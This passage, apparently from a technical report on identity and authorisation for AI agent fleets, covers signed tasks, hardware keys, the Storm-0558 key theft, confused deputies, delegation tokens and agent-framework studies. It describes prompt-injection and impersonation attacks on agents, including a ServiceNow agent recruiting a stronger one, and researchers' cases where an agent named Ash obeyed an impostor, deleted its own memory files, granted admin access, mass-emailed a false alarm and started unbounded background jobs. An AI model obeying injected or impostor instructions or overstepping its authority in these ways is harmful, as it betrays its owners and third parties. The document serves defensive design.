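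Wiz found that strangers could also write to the tables, so neither measure would have been enough here. An attacker could have replaced an agent's public key with their own and then passed every check as that agent. Thousands of agents read the posts, so an attacker could also have influenced them without impersonating anyone, by adding hidden instructions to a popular post. In the example fleet, the workers' lists of trusted keys also need protection against unauthorized changes, even though anyone may read them.

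### Keys held in hardware

Proof of possession moves the risk from the token to the private key. If the key is in a file or in ordinary memory, an intruder who takes over the machine can copy it. A hardware security module (HSM) is a separate device that stores the key and signs with it. The planner sends the HSM a digest of the task and gets back a signature, while the key stays inside the device.

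*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) is a NIST draft for US federal agencies and their cloud providers. It compares four ways of holding the keys that sign tokens and ties each method to the harm that a break-in could do.

| Where the key is | Weakness | Permitted for |
|---|---|---|
| An HSM | None listed, though the alternatives can be faster or cheaper | All systems, and the only choice for those with a high potential impact |
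| A security chip or protected area in the server | Fewer security features, and often less isolation from the server's other parts | Systems with a moderate or low impact |
| Confidential computing, in which the processor hides part of the memory from the operating system | More places to attack than in a separate device | Systems with a moderate or low impact |
| A separate place in software | Easier to copy or leak | Systems with a low impact |

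Even the best of these does not stop an intruder who controls the planner's machine. The HSM signs whatever digest the planner's program sends, and the intruder can run that program or send digests in its place. A digest does not reveal what the task orders, so the HSM has no basis for refusing it. Fett and colleagues describe the same limit in web browsers, where hostile code inside a program can use a key that it cannot extract. They think there is most likely no feasible defence at that level other than keeping the hostile code out.

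Fett and colleagues warn that an intruder's code could also sign DPoP proofs dated in the future and copy them out for later use. A server can block these proofs by requiring each one to include a nonce that the server has just supplied.

Signed tasks have the same weakness. Suppose an intruder controls the planner's machine from 12:10 to 12:20 and has it sign 500 tasks with creation times spread over the following week. The intruder does not have the key, but each task will look fresh when its creation time arrives. If the planner gets a new key with every certificate, these tasks become useless when the current certificate expires, within the hour. If the key stays in the hardware and only the certificate changes, the intruder can attach each new certificate to the old signatures, and the tasks will work all week.

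A hardware-held key should change as often as its certificate does. The operators could also put a small signing service between the planner and the HSM, on its own machine. The service would receive the whole task, set the creation time from its own clock, and sign no more than an agreed number of tasks a minute. It would also record every task it signed. An intruder on the planner's machine could still get false tasks signed, but only at the permitted rate and only while the intrusion lasted, and could not erase the record from there.

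For the example fleet, an HSM seems more valuable for the issuer than for the planner. A copied planner key is useful for at most an hour, because its certificate then expires. The issuer's key typically lasts much longer, and a thief could use it to create a certificate for anyone.

### Storm-0558 and the stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments, and in 503 related personal accounts. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Several sources link the group to the Chinese government. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how the group got in.

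Microsoft's mail service let users in if they presented a token signed with one of Microsoft's private keys. Storm-0558 had one of these keys, which Microsoft had created in 2016, so the group could forge a token for any user without that user's password.

Two faults made the key much more powerful than it should have been. Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021, but engineers still had to replace the keys for its consumer accounts by hand. After this process contributed to a major outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing the keys. It also had no alarm to alert staff to the age of active keys.

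The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft had begun to publish its consumer and business keys in one list, for customers who wanted a single place to look them up. But it had not adequately updated the code libraries that checked tokens, so some programs, including the mail service for businesses and governments, accepted a signature from any key on the list.

The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, because the department's security team had written a rule that compared each program's mailbox access with the usual pattern. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft provided only with a more expensive licence. By 27 June Microsoft had invalidated the key and cleared the stored data that still relied on it. Microsoft's own systems no longer signed tokens with that key, so every token signed with it was forged, and investigators could use those tokens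 to trace what the group had done.

Nobody has established how the group got the key, although Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 Microsoft announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It later found that it had no dump containing the key, but did not correct the announcement until March 2024. In 2021 the same group had entered Microsoft's corporate network by copying an employee's authentication token and replaying it. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion is connected to the theft of the key but has no direct evidence. If it is, a single stolen bearer token helped the group get a key that could sign tokens for anyone.

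Proof of possession would not have stopped the forgeries, because someone who forges a token can bind it to their own key. Hardware storage would have kept the stolen key out of any crash dump, but nobody knows how the key got out, so it might not have prevented the theft.

The Cyber Safety Review Board judged the intrusion preventable, partly because other cloud companies had defences that Microsoft lacked. Google records the tokens it issues in a database where it can, so a forged token has no matching entry. Amazon and Oracle have customers sign each request, so there is no bearer token to copy. The Board learned of these practices mainly from the companies themselves, so its account of them may be too favourable.

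### What Microsoft has changed

Microsoft has since addressed most of the faults the Board identified. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that in September 2024 it moved the signing keys for both consumer and business accounts into hardware modules that replace them automatically. It then moved the consumer signing service to confidential computing. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025) quotes Charlie Bell, Microsoft's head of security, who wrote that the changes address the methods "we suspect" the group used, so Microsoft had still not confirmed those methods nearly two years after the intrusion.

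By November 2025, according to Microsoft, about 95% of the machines that sign tokens for business accounts used confidential computing. Microsoft had also narrowed the scope of sensitive keys and checked more than 94% of its business-account tokens with a standard code library. A standard library would not have prevented the 2023 fault, which was in shared libraries. It does allow one correction to reach every service that uses it, but up to 6% of the tokens still went through other code.

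Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), from July, reports 98.7% isolation of credentials between separate parts of its systems, up from about 94% in April 2025. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three of the programme's objectives as complete and three as nearly complete, with significant progress on twelve more. These figures are all Microsoft's own, and they count every machine and credential equally, though a single exception could matter a great deal if it gave access to a signing key.

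### The example fleet's issuer

The operators of the example fleet could easily repeat Microsoft's second mistake. Suppose they run a test fleet with its own issuer and, to save work, give all machines one file that lists both issuers' public keys. An engineer who can issue a planner's certificate in the test fleet can then command the live fleet. The file for live workers should contain only the live issuer's key.

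The first mistake is harder to avoid because replacing an issuer's key can stop the whole fleet. A safer procedure separates the steps:

1. The issuer creates a new key pair and sends the public key to every worker, but goes on signing with the old key.
2. When all 200 workers have confirmed that they hold the new public key, the issuer starts signing with the new private key.
3. The workers keep the old public key until the last certificate signed with it has expired, which takes an hour in this fleet.
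4. The operators remove the old public key from every worker.

If the issuer switches before all the workers are ready, some of them refuse every task, and the operators may decide that replacing keys is too risky, as Microsoft did. If they forget the last step, the fleet works normally, but a thief with the old key can still create certificates. An alarm for any trusted key past its planned lifetime would reveal the mistake.

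The operators can also use Google's method. The issuer records a hash of every certificate it signs, and the workers log a hash of the certificate that came with each task. The planner renews its certificate every 30 minutes, so the issuer should record about 48 planner certificates a day, plus one for each restart. If the workers' logs contain a planner certificate that the issuer did not record, somebody else has the issuer's key. Like the planner's log of tasks, this record is useful only if the intruder cannot write to it, so it has to be on a different machine from the issuer.

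## Deciding whether a verified agent may create the task

A worker that has checked a task's signature, addressee and times knows that the planner created it. The worker must also use a rule to check whether the planner may order this work. Without such a rule, worker 17 can have untested code put on the live servers by creating a task under its own name.

A list of trusted agents would stop worker 17, but it would not show whether a trusted agent is acting for someone who has no right to create the task.

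### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a fault at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler that let them choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

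The operating system correctly identified the program requesting write access to the file, and that program had permission. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own permission and that of the customer who ran it. The compiler could not specify which one it was using for a particular file.

Checking file names would not have solved this, because some people could legitimately send output to that directory, and it held other sensitive files besides the billing records. Tymshare gave programs a way to choose between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's solution is a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and permits its holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A customer who could not write to the billing file would have no capability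 for it, and so could not give one to the compiler.

A planner that reads bug reports is in the same position as the compiler. It is allowed to order changes to live servers, but a stranger who writes a bug report is not. If the planner follows an instruction in the report, the workers see only the planner's authority.

### A ServiceNow agent that recruited a stronger one

In November 2025 The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025) reported another finding by Aaron Costello, who had discovered the flaw in ServiceNow's chat interface a month earlier. This attack needed no false identity. ServiceNow's agents can find one another and hand over work that they cannot do themselves, and AppOmni describes how Costello exploited this:

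1. He created a user who could file support tickets but could not read other people's.
2. As that user, he filed a ticket with instructions to agents in its description.
3. An administrator asked an agent that sorts tickets to process it.
4. The sorting agent followed the instructions and recruited an agent that could change records.
5. The recruited agent copied a confidential ticket's contents into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them.

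The agents ran with the administrator's rights because the administrator had started the work. In other tests, Costello got agents to give an attacker's account the administrator role. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

The attack depended on three default settings: the language model could search for other agents, the agents belonged to the same team, and each was discoverable. ServiceNow told Costello that this behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation. AppOmni (2025) had a reason to publicize the danger because it announced a product against such attacks that same month, but ServiceNow's reply supports AppOmni's description of how the agents behave.

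AppOmni recommends putting agents with different duties on separate teams and requiring a user's approval before an agent uses a powerful tool. Separate teams limit which agents a deceived agent can recruit. A narrower rule that let the sorting agent pass on only work about the ticket it was sorting would have prevented access to the confidential ticket.

### What a rule must name

A rule for creating tasks needs six parts, and leaving any of them out allows a different abuse.

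| Part of the rule | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Creator | Any agent with a valid identity creates the task |
| Worker | A weak agent recruits a stronger one |
| Type of task | An agent that may order tests orders a change to live servers |
| Resources | An agent that needs one ticket reaches all of them |
| Limits on number and time | A thief with the planner's key orders a thousand changes as easily as one |
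| On whose behalf | A stranger's bug report gets the planner's authority |

The last part is the hardest to fill in because some tasks aren't started by a person. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* separates agents that act for a user from agents triggered by a schedule, an alarm or another agent. It requires the first kind to stay within the user's permissions. For a scheduled task, the rule can name the engineer responsible for the schedule.

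When the planner acts for somebody, the task should have only the rights that both of them hold:

authority of the task = planner's rights ∩ person's rights

The symbol ∩ means "what the two sets have in common". Tymshare's compiler effectively had the union of the two sets, because it could write to any file that either it or the customer could. But shared rights alone are too narrow for some purposes. A compiler limited to them could not have kept its statistics, because no customer could write to the statistics file. The planner also needs its own rights to write to its task log, which the engineers it works for should not be able to change. The planner's software therefore has to specify which authority it is using for each action.

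### The example fleet's rules

The operators could start with four rules and refuse everything else.

| Creator | Worker | Type of task | Resources | Limits | On whose behalf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Any of the 200 | Edit code and run tests | One program's code and the test servers | 40 a minute | An engineer, or the bug-report mailbox |
| Planner | The 10 on call | Deploy a build | One program, and only a build that passed its tests | 4 an hour | An engineer responsible for that program |
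| A worker that is editing code | Any other worker | Run tests | The program it is editing | 5 for each editing task | The same party as in its own task |
| Scheduler | The 20 that run nightly tests | Run all the tests | The test servers | 1 a night | The engineer responsible for the schedule |

Worker 17 can still ask for tests when it is editing code, but no rule lets it order a deployment. A thief with a copy of the planner's key can order at most four deployments an hour, and only of builds that passed their tests. If a hidden instruction in a bug report misleads the planner, the resulting task belongs to the mailbox, so it can change code but cannot deploy the change. The bad change may still pass its tests and go live when an engineer asks for a release, so somebody should review code that began with a stranger's report.

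These rules work only if ordinary code can apply them. The instruction in a task is prose, and a program cannot reliably tell whether a paragraph asks for a test or a deployment. The task's type, resources, limits and the person who requested it therefore need their own signed fields. The planner's software must fill in the person from the login or mailbox that the request came through. If the language model filled in that field, a hidden instruction could make it name an engineer who had not made the request.

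The fields also have to restrict what the worker can do. Suppose a task has the type "run tests" but its text asks worker 80 to deploy build 498. If worker 80 has a permanent right to deploy, it might deploy the build despite the task's type. The service that carries out deployments therefore needs to check the task's authority again.

The limit of four deployments an hour needs a shared counter. If each of the 10 workers on call keeps its own, the fleet could make 40 deployments an hour. The rules also need to be stored where no worker can edit them, so they can't be in the code the fleet maintains.

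Operators quickly notice rules that are too strict because the logs fill with refused tasks that have valid signatures, usually after the fleet starts a new kind of work. An engineer in a hurry may then add a rule that allows the planner to order "any" task. A rule that is too loose causes no errors, so operators have to look for it, for example by listing every permission that no task has used for 90 days.

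### Passing on authority with Token Exchange

People who have no proper way to delegate often share their credentials instead. The Decentralized Identity Foundation gives the example of Bob, who is allowed to read Alice's file and wants Carol to read it too. Only Alice can add Carol to the file's access list, so if Alice is away, Bob will probably give Carol his password. In a fleet of agents, this would mean giving the planner an engineer's login.

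Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a better way, also known as RFC 8693. A program exchanges one token for another that suits the next step:

1. An engineer logs in and asks the planner to repair the company's shop program. The planner receives a token that identifies the engineer.
2. The planner sends that token to the issuer as the "subject token", with an "actor token" that identifies the planner. It can also name the service it wants to use and the rights it wants there.
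3. The issuer validates both tokens and checks its policy on who may act for whom.
4. The issuer returns a new token that identifies the engineer as the person represented and the planner as the one acting.

A worker or service that receives the new token can apply a rule to both names. A token can also list earlier actors, forming a delegation chain that records who passed authority to whom.

Jones and colleagues call the arrangement in step 4 delegation. They use "impersonation" for an authorized alternative in which the new token identifies only the engineer, so the planner is indistinguishable from the engineer wherever the token is valid. Because the word usually refers to an attack, an operator who sees "supports impersonation" in a product description should check which meaning applies. Delegation is the better choice for a fleet because, under authorized impersonation, if the planner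 orders a faulty deployment, the log shows only the engineer's name.

The standard leaves several decisions to the operators. It lets an issuer accept requests from programs that have not authenticated, so anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others. It allows, but does not require, the issuer to return a token with fewer rights than the original. The exchange creates no lasting link between the two tokens. If the operators revoke the engineer's token at 12:10, the planner's new token may keep working until it expires, unless they have added a way to revoke both.

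### A chain in which authority narrows

Attenuation means narrowing authority each time one program passes it to another. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a token whose authority any holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. A macaroon contains a list of limits, called caveats, and a tag made with a chain of message authentication codes.

The issuer starts with a secret key K and a name for the grant:

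t0 = MAC(K, "grant 7341")

It keeps t0 to itself. For each limit, the current holder uses the last tag as the key for the next one, then passes on the list of limits and the new tag but not the old tag. In the example fleet, an engineer's request for a repair to the shop program could lead to three handovers:

| Handover | Limit added | Tag passed on | What the receiver may do |
|---|---|---|---|
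| Issuer to planner | Shop program only; edit, test or deploy; until 14:00 | t1 = MAC(t0, limit 1) | Edit, test and deploy the shop program until 14:00 |
| Planner to worker 80 | Edit or test; until 13:00 | t2 = MAC(t1, limit 2) | Edit and test it until 13:00 |
| Worker 80 to worker 17 | Test; until 12:30 | t3 = MAC(t2, limit 3) | Test it until 12:30 |

Worker 17 presents the grant's name, the three limits and t3 to the service that runs tests. The service has K, so it can recompute all four tags in order and compare the last one with t3. It then checks that the request satisfies every limit. The earliest expiry in the token applies (Madden, 2024), which here is 12:30.

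Now suppose worker 17 wants to deploy a build.

| What worker 17 tries | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Deletes limit 3 | The shorter list needs the tag t2, which nobody can feasibly compute from t3 |
| Changes "test" to "deploy" in limit 3 | The service computes a different tag and refuses the token |
| Adds a fourth limit that permits deployment until 18:00 | The new tag is valid, but the request must also satisfy limit 3, which permits only tests |
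| Gets t2 from worker 80 | Worker 17 can now edit code until 13:00, but limit 2 still rules out deployment |

The last attempt gains something because this macaroon is a bearer token. Requiring proof of possession would prevent that if worker 80 kept its private key secret. Even without that protection, worker 17 cannot get more authority than the agent it stole from.

A service needs K to check macaroons and could also use K to create grants, so only a few well-guarded services should have it. Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures instead, so all 200 workers could safely check its tokens. Macaroons also have no formal standard, which Madden lists as one reason not to use them.

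Both designs let a holder narrow a token but do not require it to. If the planner passes its token to worker 80 unchanged, worker 80 can deploy. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Control the Chain, Secure the System* lists the lack of narrowing at each handover as a structural gap in agent systems. Operators can detect this by comparing each token's limits with those of the token it came from. If they are identical, the sender passed on all its authority.

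With Token Exchange, the issuer takes part in every handover, so it can enforce narrowing by refusing requests that are too broad, and it can record the chain. But if the issuer fails, nobody can delegate, whereas macaroon holders can carry on delegating. At 30 tasks a minute, the extra work for an issuer is trivial, so Token Exchange seems the better starting point for the example fleet.

### How well current frameworks confine an agent

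In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) look for such controls in three widely used agent frameworks and in MCP's authorization rules. They assume that an attacker fully controls the output of an agent's language model, and test whether the agent can still exceed the authority it was given. From this they derive eight requirements, including narrower rights at each handover, credentials tied to one program, revocation, and access decisions made outside the model.

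| Product | How Dantuluri and Sundi examined it | Requirements it meets by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | They ran it with a scripted agent in place of a language model | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | They inspected the code that runs tools | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | They inspected the code that runs tools | None |
| MCP authorization, July 2026 version | They analysed the specification | One in full, short-lived credentials, and five in part |

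A script was a reasonable substitute for a model in the LangGraph test because the test checked whether the framework would stop a forbidden action once an agent had asked for it, and LangGraph did not. None of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system, as Dantuluri and Sundi point out, so developers have to add one. Their paper also cites an independent audit by Mellafe Zuvic that reached the same conclusion about LangGraph.

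The results for MCP are less certain because Dantuluri and Sundi rate it twice, with conflicting results. Among frameworks, they rate MCP as having partial support for key replacement and revocation and none for audit records. Among standards, they rate it the reverse. In both ratings, MCP does not narrow authority as it passes from one agent to the next.

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a service that sits between the agents and their tools, in about 160 lines of Python. At each handover, the broker issues a new token that has fewer rights, expires soon and works only for the receiving agent. It also checks every tool call and records the chain of handovers. For comparison, they built a default system in which all agents share one powerful bearer token and the language model decides what to allow.

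| Test | Default system | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| Four threats: confused deputy, stolen token, escalation through prompt injection, compromised sub-agent | All four succeed | Blocks all four |
| Actions that a compromised sub-agent can reach, out of 8,100, in 2,000 random scenarios | 8,100 every time | 1.5 on average |
| 11 attacks on the broker's own design | Not applicable | Resists all 11 |
| 200,000 random or altered tokens | Not applicable | Accepts none |

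These results show that the broker's code does what its designers intended, but they are weak evidence of how much a real fleet would gain. The default system has none of the eight protections, so it was bound to fail. The figure of 8,100 is the number of actions in the synthetic environment, and 1.5 is the average size of the task that the sub-agent received. With 81,000 actions and the same tasks, the improvement would look ten times larger. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge this and say the important result is that a sub-agent's reach depends on its task, however large the environment is.

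The 200,000 rejected tokens are little evidence that the broker is well designed. A 128-bit tag has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so random guesses would almost certainly fail against a badly designed broker too. The 11 deliberate attacks are more informative because they include attempts to remove a limit and to exchange a token for a broader one.

The broker only partly protects against the confused deputy problem. It reduces the damage by refusing actions outside the delegated task, but an agent with the right to deploy the shop program could still follow a hidden instruction to deploy the wrong build.

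One attack on the broker succeeded, in which a thief presented the victim's identity along with its stolen token. The broker relies on another system to establish who is calling, which Dantuluri and Sundi state as an assumption. In the example fleet, the loose SPIRE rule that gave worker 17 the planner's identity would therefore have defeated the broker as well.

Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They have not released the broker's code, so nobody else can repeat their tests. They also have not connected the broker to any of the frameworks or tried it with a live language model. They report that each decision takes 2.6 microseconds, excluding network time. Even if the network added a few milliseconds, the check would take far less time than a language model needs to answer.

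### Agents that misuse authority they really have

A broker requires somebody to set out in advance what each agent may do, but in some systems nobody has the whole plan. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studies fleets that have no planner and whose agents belong to different operators. Each agent does the part of a task it can handle and passes the rest to another agent of its choice.

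The attacker in their study is a genuine member of the system and cannot forge messages from other agents. It can still rewrite the user's task before passing it on, alter the record of finished work, or declare itself the coordinator so that everything passes through it. In the worst cases, the attacks caused 100% of tasks to fail and raised the use of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, by 7.7 times.

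Narrower permissions would not stop an agent from returning a false answer to a question it was allowed to answer. Laws and colleagues instead have the agents produce a cryptographic record of every action. An auditor program later checks the record and uses a language model to assess whether the actions made sense. It detected 98% of attacks and identified the agent responsible. Checking afterwards is useful when a wrong answer can be withdrawn, but the example fleet would already have deployed the faulty build. The detection rate also doesn't measure how often the auditor flags agents that did nothing wrong. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the example fleet's 43,200 daily tasks, somebody would have to investigate 432 false alarms a day.

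SAGA, an architecture that Syros and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, controls contact between agents before any work begins. Users register their agents with a central provider and set a policy on which other agents may contact theirs. An agent that satisfies the policy gets a token that lets it contact the other agent for a limited time and a limited number of requests.

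| Design | When it acts | What it can stop or find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA | Before one agent contacts another | Contact from agents that the policy excludes, and too many requests | A harmful request from an agent that the policy admits |
| Dantuluri and Sundi's broker | Before each tool call | Actions outside the delegated task | Harmful actions inside it |
| Laws and colleagues' auditor | After the work | Altered tasks and false results, with the agent responsible | Harm that nobody can undo |

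For a fleet with one operator and one planner, rules like the four above cover most of what SAGA's contact policies would add, and the broker's check on each tool call is a more valuable addition. SAGA is more useful when agents belong to many people who each want to decide who may contact their agents.

### Do existing identity standards suffice?

NIST's *Back to the Future* (Fisher and Galluzzo, August 2026) argues that agents mostly bring back old problems. People share their passwords with agents, developers use keys that never expire, and companies grant far more access than a job needs. Standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE already address these habits, and newer work such as Transaction Tokens extends them. Transaction Tokens carry the context of a request along a chain of programs and are meant to help narrow authority at each handover. Fisher and Galluzzo want future agent protocols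 to build on these standards, and warn that returning to the old habits would revive weaknesses that identity specialists have spent decades trying to remove.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, was more doubtful in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (October 2025). It accepted that existing standards work for simple agents within one organisation, but found them inadequate when agents work across organisations, continue working after the user has left, or pass authority through several other agents. The foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes a gap between what people expect and what developers have implemented.

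The two sides disagree less than this suggests. NIST writes in its article that the standards will have to evolve, and Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had already asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how they might need to change. In October 2026 NIST followed with ten principles, which Booth and three co-authors set out in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all of them, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

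Whether the existing standards work together is still disputed. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft by an independent author, says that current specifications provide building blocks but no consistent way across token types to represent an agent acting for somebody. Dantuluri and Sundi likewise found that none of the nine standards and designs they compared met all eight of their requirements. Two products can therefore both support Token Exchange but use different fields to identify the agent.

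Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 MCP servers on the internet. More than 40% offered tools with no authentication, although OAuth was available to them, so missing standards do not explain the most basic failures. But all 119 of the OAuth servers the researchers tested had at least one authentication flaw, which suggests that the standards are also hard to apply correctly.

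For the example fleet, the existing standards are probably enough. One company runs the planner, the workers and the issuer, so it can choose the fields and make every program read them the same way. If it accepted tasks from a supplier's agents, both companies would have to agree on those fields, and on whose rules apply when a supplier's agent delegates to another company's agent.

Some commenters on NIST's article, including several vendors promoting their own products, object that better standards cannot solve the problem. One argues that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. This is correct, and it applies equally to human employees with access to live servers. But a person usually notices an absurd request in a bug report, and a language model may not. According to Biometric Update, NIST addresses the confused deputy problem by combining delegation,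 minimal rights, rules kept separate from the agent's own choices, and access decisions that always give the same result for the same request.

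## Keeping the identity decision out of the language model

Every rule for creating tasks depends on the creator's name. If worker 80's language model infers that name from the text it has read, an intruder can bypass the fleet's keys and certificates just by writing a convincing message. Developers rarely choose this design deliberately. It usually arises because a program passes the model a whole message, including the sender's name, and leaves the model to work out who sent it.

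### Why a model is a poor judge of identity

A language model receives the operators' standing instructions, the planner's task, a web page and a stranger's bug report as one long sequence of text. The claim "I am the planner" is the same kind of text as the order that follows it, so anyone who can write the order can also write the claim. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues conclude from this in *Agents of Chaos* that a model cannot reliably authenticate instructions.

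The sequence does contain some trustworthy evidence, though. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that the software preparing the input puts special markers between messages, each followed by a role such as "user" or "tool". Nobody can put a real marker inside a message, because the software converts the same characters into ordinary text. Even a very small network could find the role of any passage by going back to the last real marker and reading the word after it.

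Actual models infer the role of text partly from its content, since a short instruction usually comes from a user and a block of structured data usually comes from a tool. They also rely on anything that resembles a boundary between messages. These shortcuts nearly always give the right role on training data, so ordinary training does not remove them. An attacker can write text for which the shortcuts give the wrong role, which Edelman and colleagues call role spoofing.

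Even a model that interpreted every role correctly could not identify tasks from the planner, because the roles distinguish users from tools but not one agent from another. If worker 80's program gives every incoming task the "user" role, tasks from the planner and worker 17 look the same to the model.

A model also starts each conversation without the evidence from earlier ones, unless the surrounding program supplies it. An impostor the model has just caught can therefore try again in a new conversation.

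### An impostor who changed channels

Shapira and colleagues saw this happen in February 2026. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, persistent memory, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of the command line. Each also had an owner who was entitled to direct it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

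In their eighth published case, a researcher kept asking an agent named Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and asked again in the same channel. Discord gives every account a user ID that stays the same when the display name changes. Ash compared the IDs and refused again.

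The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation there, or the suspicions recorded in it, and it accepted the name. It deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character on the researcher's orders. It also changed its own name and gave the researcher administrative access.

The impostor's user ID never matched the owner's. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's standing instructions so that the model can compare it with the sender's in any channel, though they call this a partial remedy that works only on Discord. It also leaves the comparison to the model. A few lines of ordinary code could compare the IDs before the model received the message, and would do so the same way in every channel.

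In case 11, which took place after the two weeks, a researcher used the same method to pose as Chris. She told Ash about an invented emergency and asked it to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed its full mailing list and other people. It also tried to post the warning on Moltbook, which had suspended its account for an unrelated reason. The emails did come from Ash, so a recipient who checked the sender would have found nothing wrong. In a fleet, an agent that accepts a false identity can pass on the impostor's orders under its own valid identity.

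Case 4 involved no false identity. A non-owner asked Ash to keep a time stamp in a file up to date and to watch the file, and Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition. The non-owner also told Ash and another agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages. The agents did so for about an hour before ending the scheduled jobs that drove the exchange. Flux had also created a job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

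This was unauthorized task creation, and scheduled jobs make it worse because one request keeps creating work after the conversation ends. Each job is also a new route into the fleet that does not appear in any inventory. A worker in the example fleet should therefore be able to schedule work only if a rule permits it, just as it needs a rule to create a task for another worker.

### What the refusals prove

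The agents also resisted several attacks. In case 12, a researcher tried to make an agent broadcast hidden instructions to other agents, using false settings and tags to claim special authority. The agent answered that "fake authority tags don't grant authority" and refused every attempt, including more than 14 variations with tags.

But the orders were openly harmful. One would have had other agents send their identifiers to a stranger and spread false news of a data wipe. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agent responded to the meaning of the requests, regardless of their format or claimed authority. The agent recognised a harmful order, which is easier than recognising a false sender. An impostor in the example fleet could order something that looks routine, such as deploying build 498.

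In case 15, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe him. To check, they messaged Andy's Discord account to ask whether Andy still controlled it, and received a yes, which a thief in control of the account would also have sent. The agents then took each other's agreement as confirmation, although both relied on the same account. They also rejected every other proof the researcher offered, so an owner who really had lost his accounts could not have regained control that way.

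Shapira and colleagues wanted to establish that such failures can happen. They did not try to estimate a failure rate, for which six agents would be too few, and they did not record every failed attempt. Several researchers tried and failed to pose as the owner before one succeeded through a new channel. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5 and the agents in case 15 ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so it is unclear whether the model or the method of attack explains the difference in outcome.

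The setup also went against OpenClaw's security advice, which is that its agents are not meant for several users and that untrusted people should not have direct access to the agents' channels. Following this advice would have kept this impostor out, but it would not have stopped a rogue process that already had access, like worker 17.

### How often a claim of authority works

*TAMAS* measures how often impersonation attacks succeed, using 50 cases, ten in each of five fields such as finance and healthcare. Each case adds a false claim of authority to a harmful request, and the attack succeeds if the agents carry out the request. The table shows the success rates for three ways of organising agents in Microsoft's AutoGen framework.

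| Model | A lead agent assigns the work | Agents take turns in a fixed order | Each agent chooses the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | 70% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 88% | 92% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 98% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90% | 54% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 44% | 40% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 88% | 92% | 76% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 80% | 88% | 92% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80% | 92% | 94% |
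| Qwen3-8B | 78% | 86% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 94% | 92% |
| Average | 78% | 80% | 82% |

With only 50 cases, a rate of 82% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so most of the differences between models mean little. The high averages are harder to dismiss, but they do not isolate the effect of the false claim, because the main results do not include a success rate for the same requests without it. The nearest comparison is the benchmark's direct prompt injection, which adds a malicious order to the user's request and needs no claim of authority. It succeeded in about 82%, 79% and 68% of cases in the three arrangements. Many of these agents apparently followed the instructions in the text regardless of its claimed source.

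In one experiment, an agent flagged a request to delete all quiz records as possibly malicious and then deleted them. Operators therefore cannot treat a warning in a model's output as a refusal.

The models are also old now, and the attacks in *TAMAS* are crude. A capable attacker might not need to claim any authority, because a genuine participant in the conversation already has some.

### Session smuggling

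Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in October 2025 with an attack it named agent session smuggling. The attack uses A2A, which lets two agents exchange many messages about one task and remember the earlier ones. In the demonstration, a financial assistant asked a research assistant for news about the AI market. The research assistant was malicious, but it was the agent the financial assistant had meant to contact.

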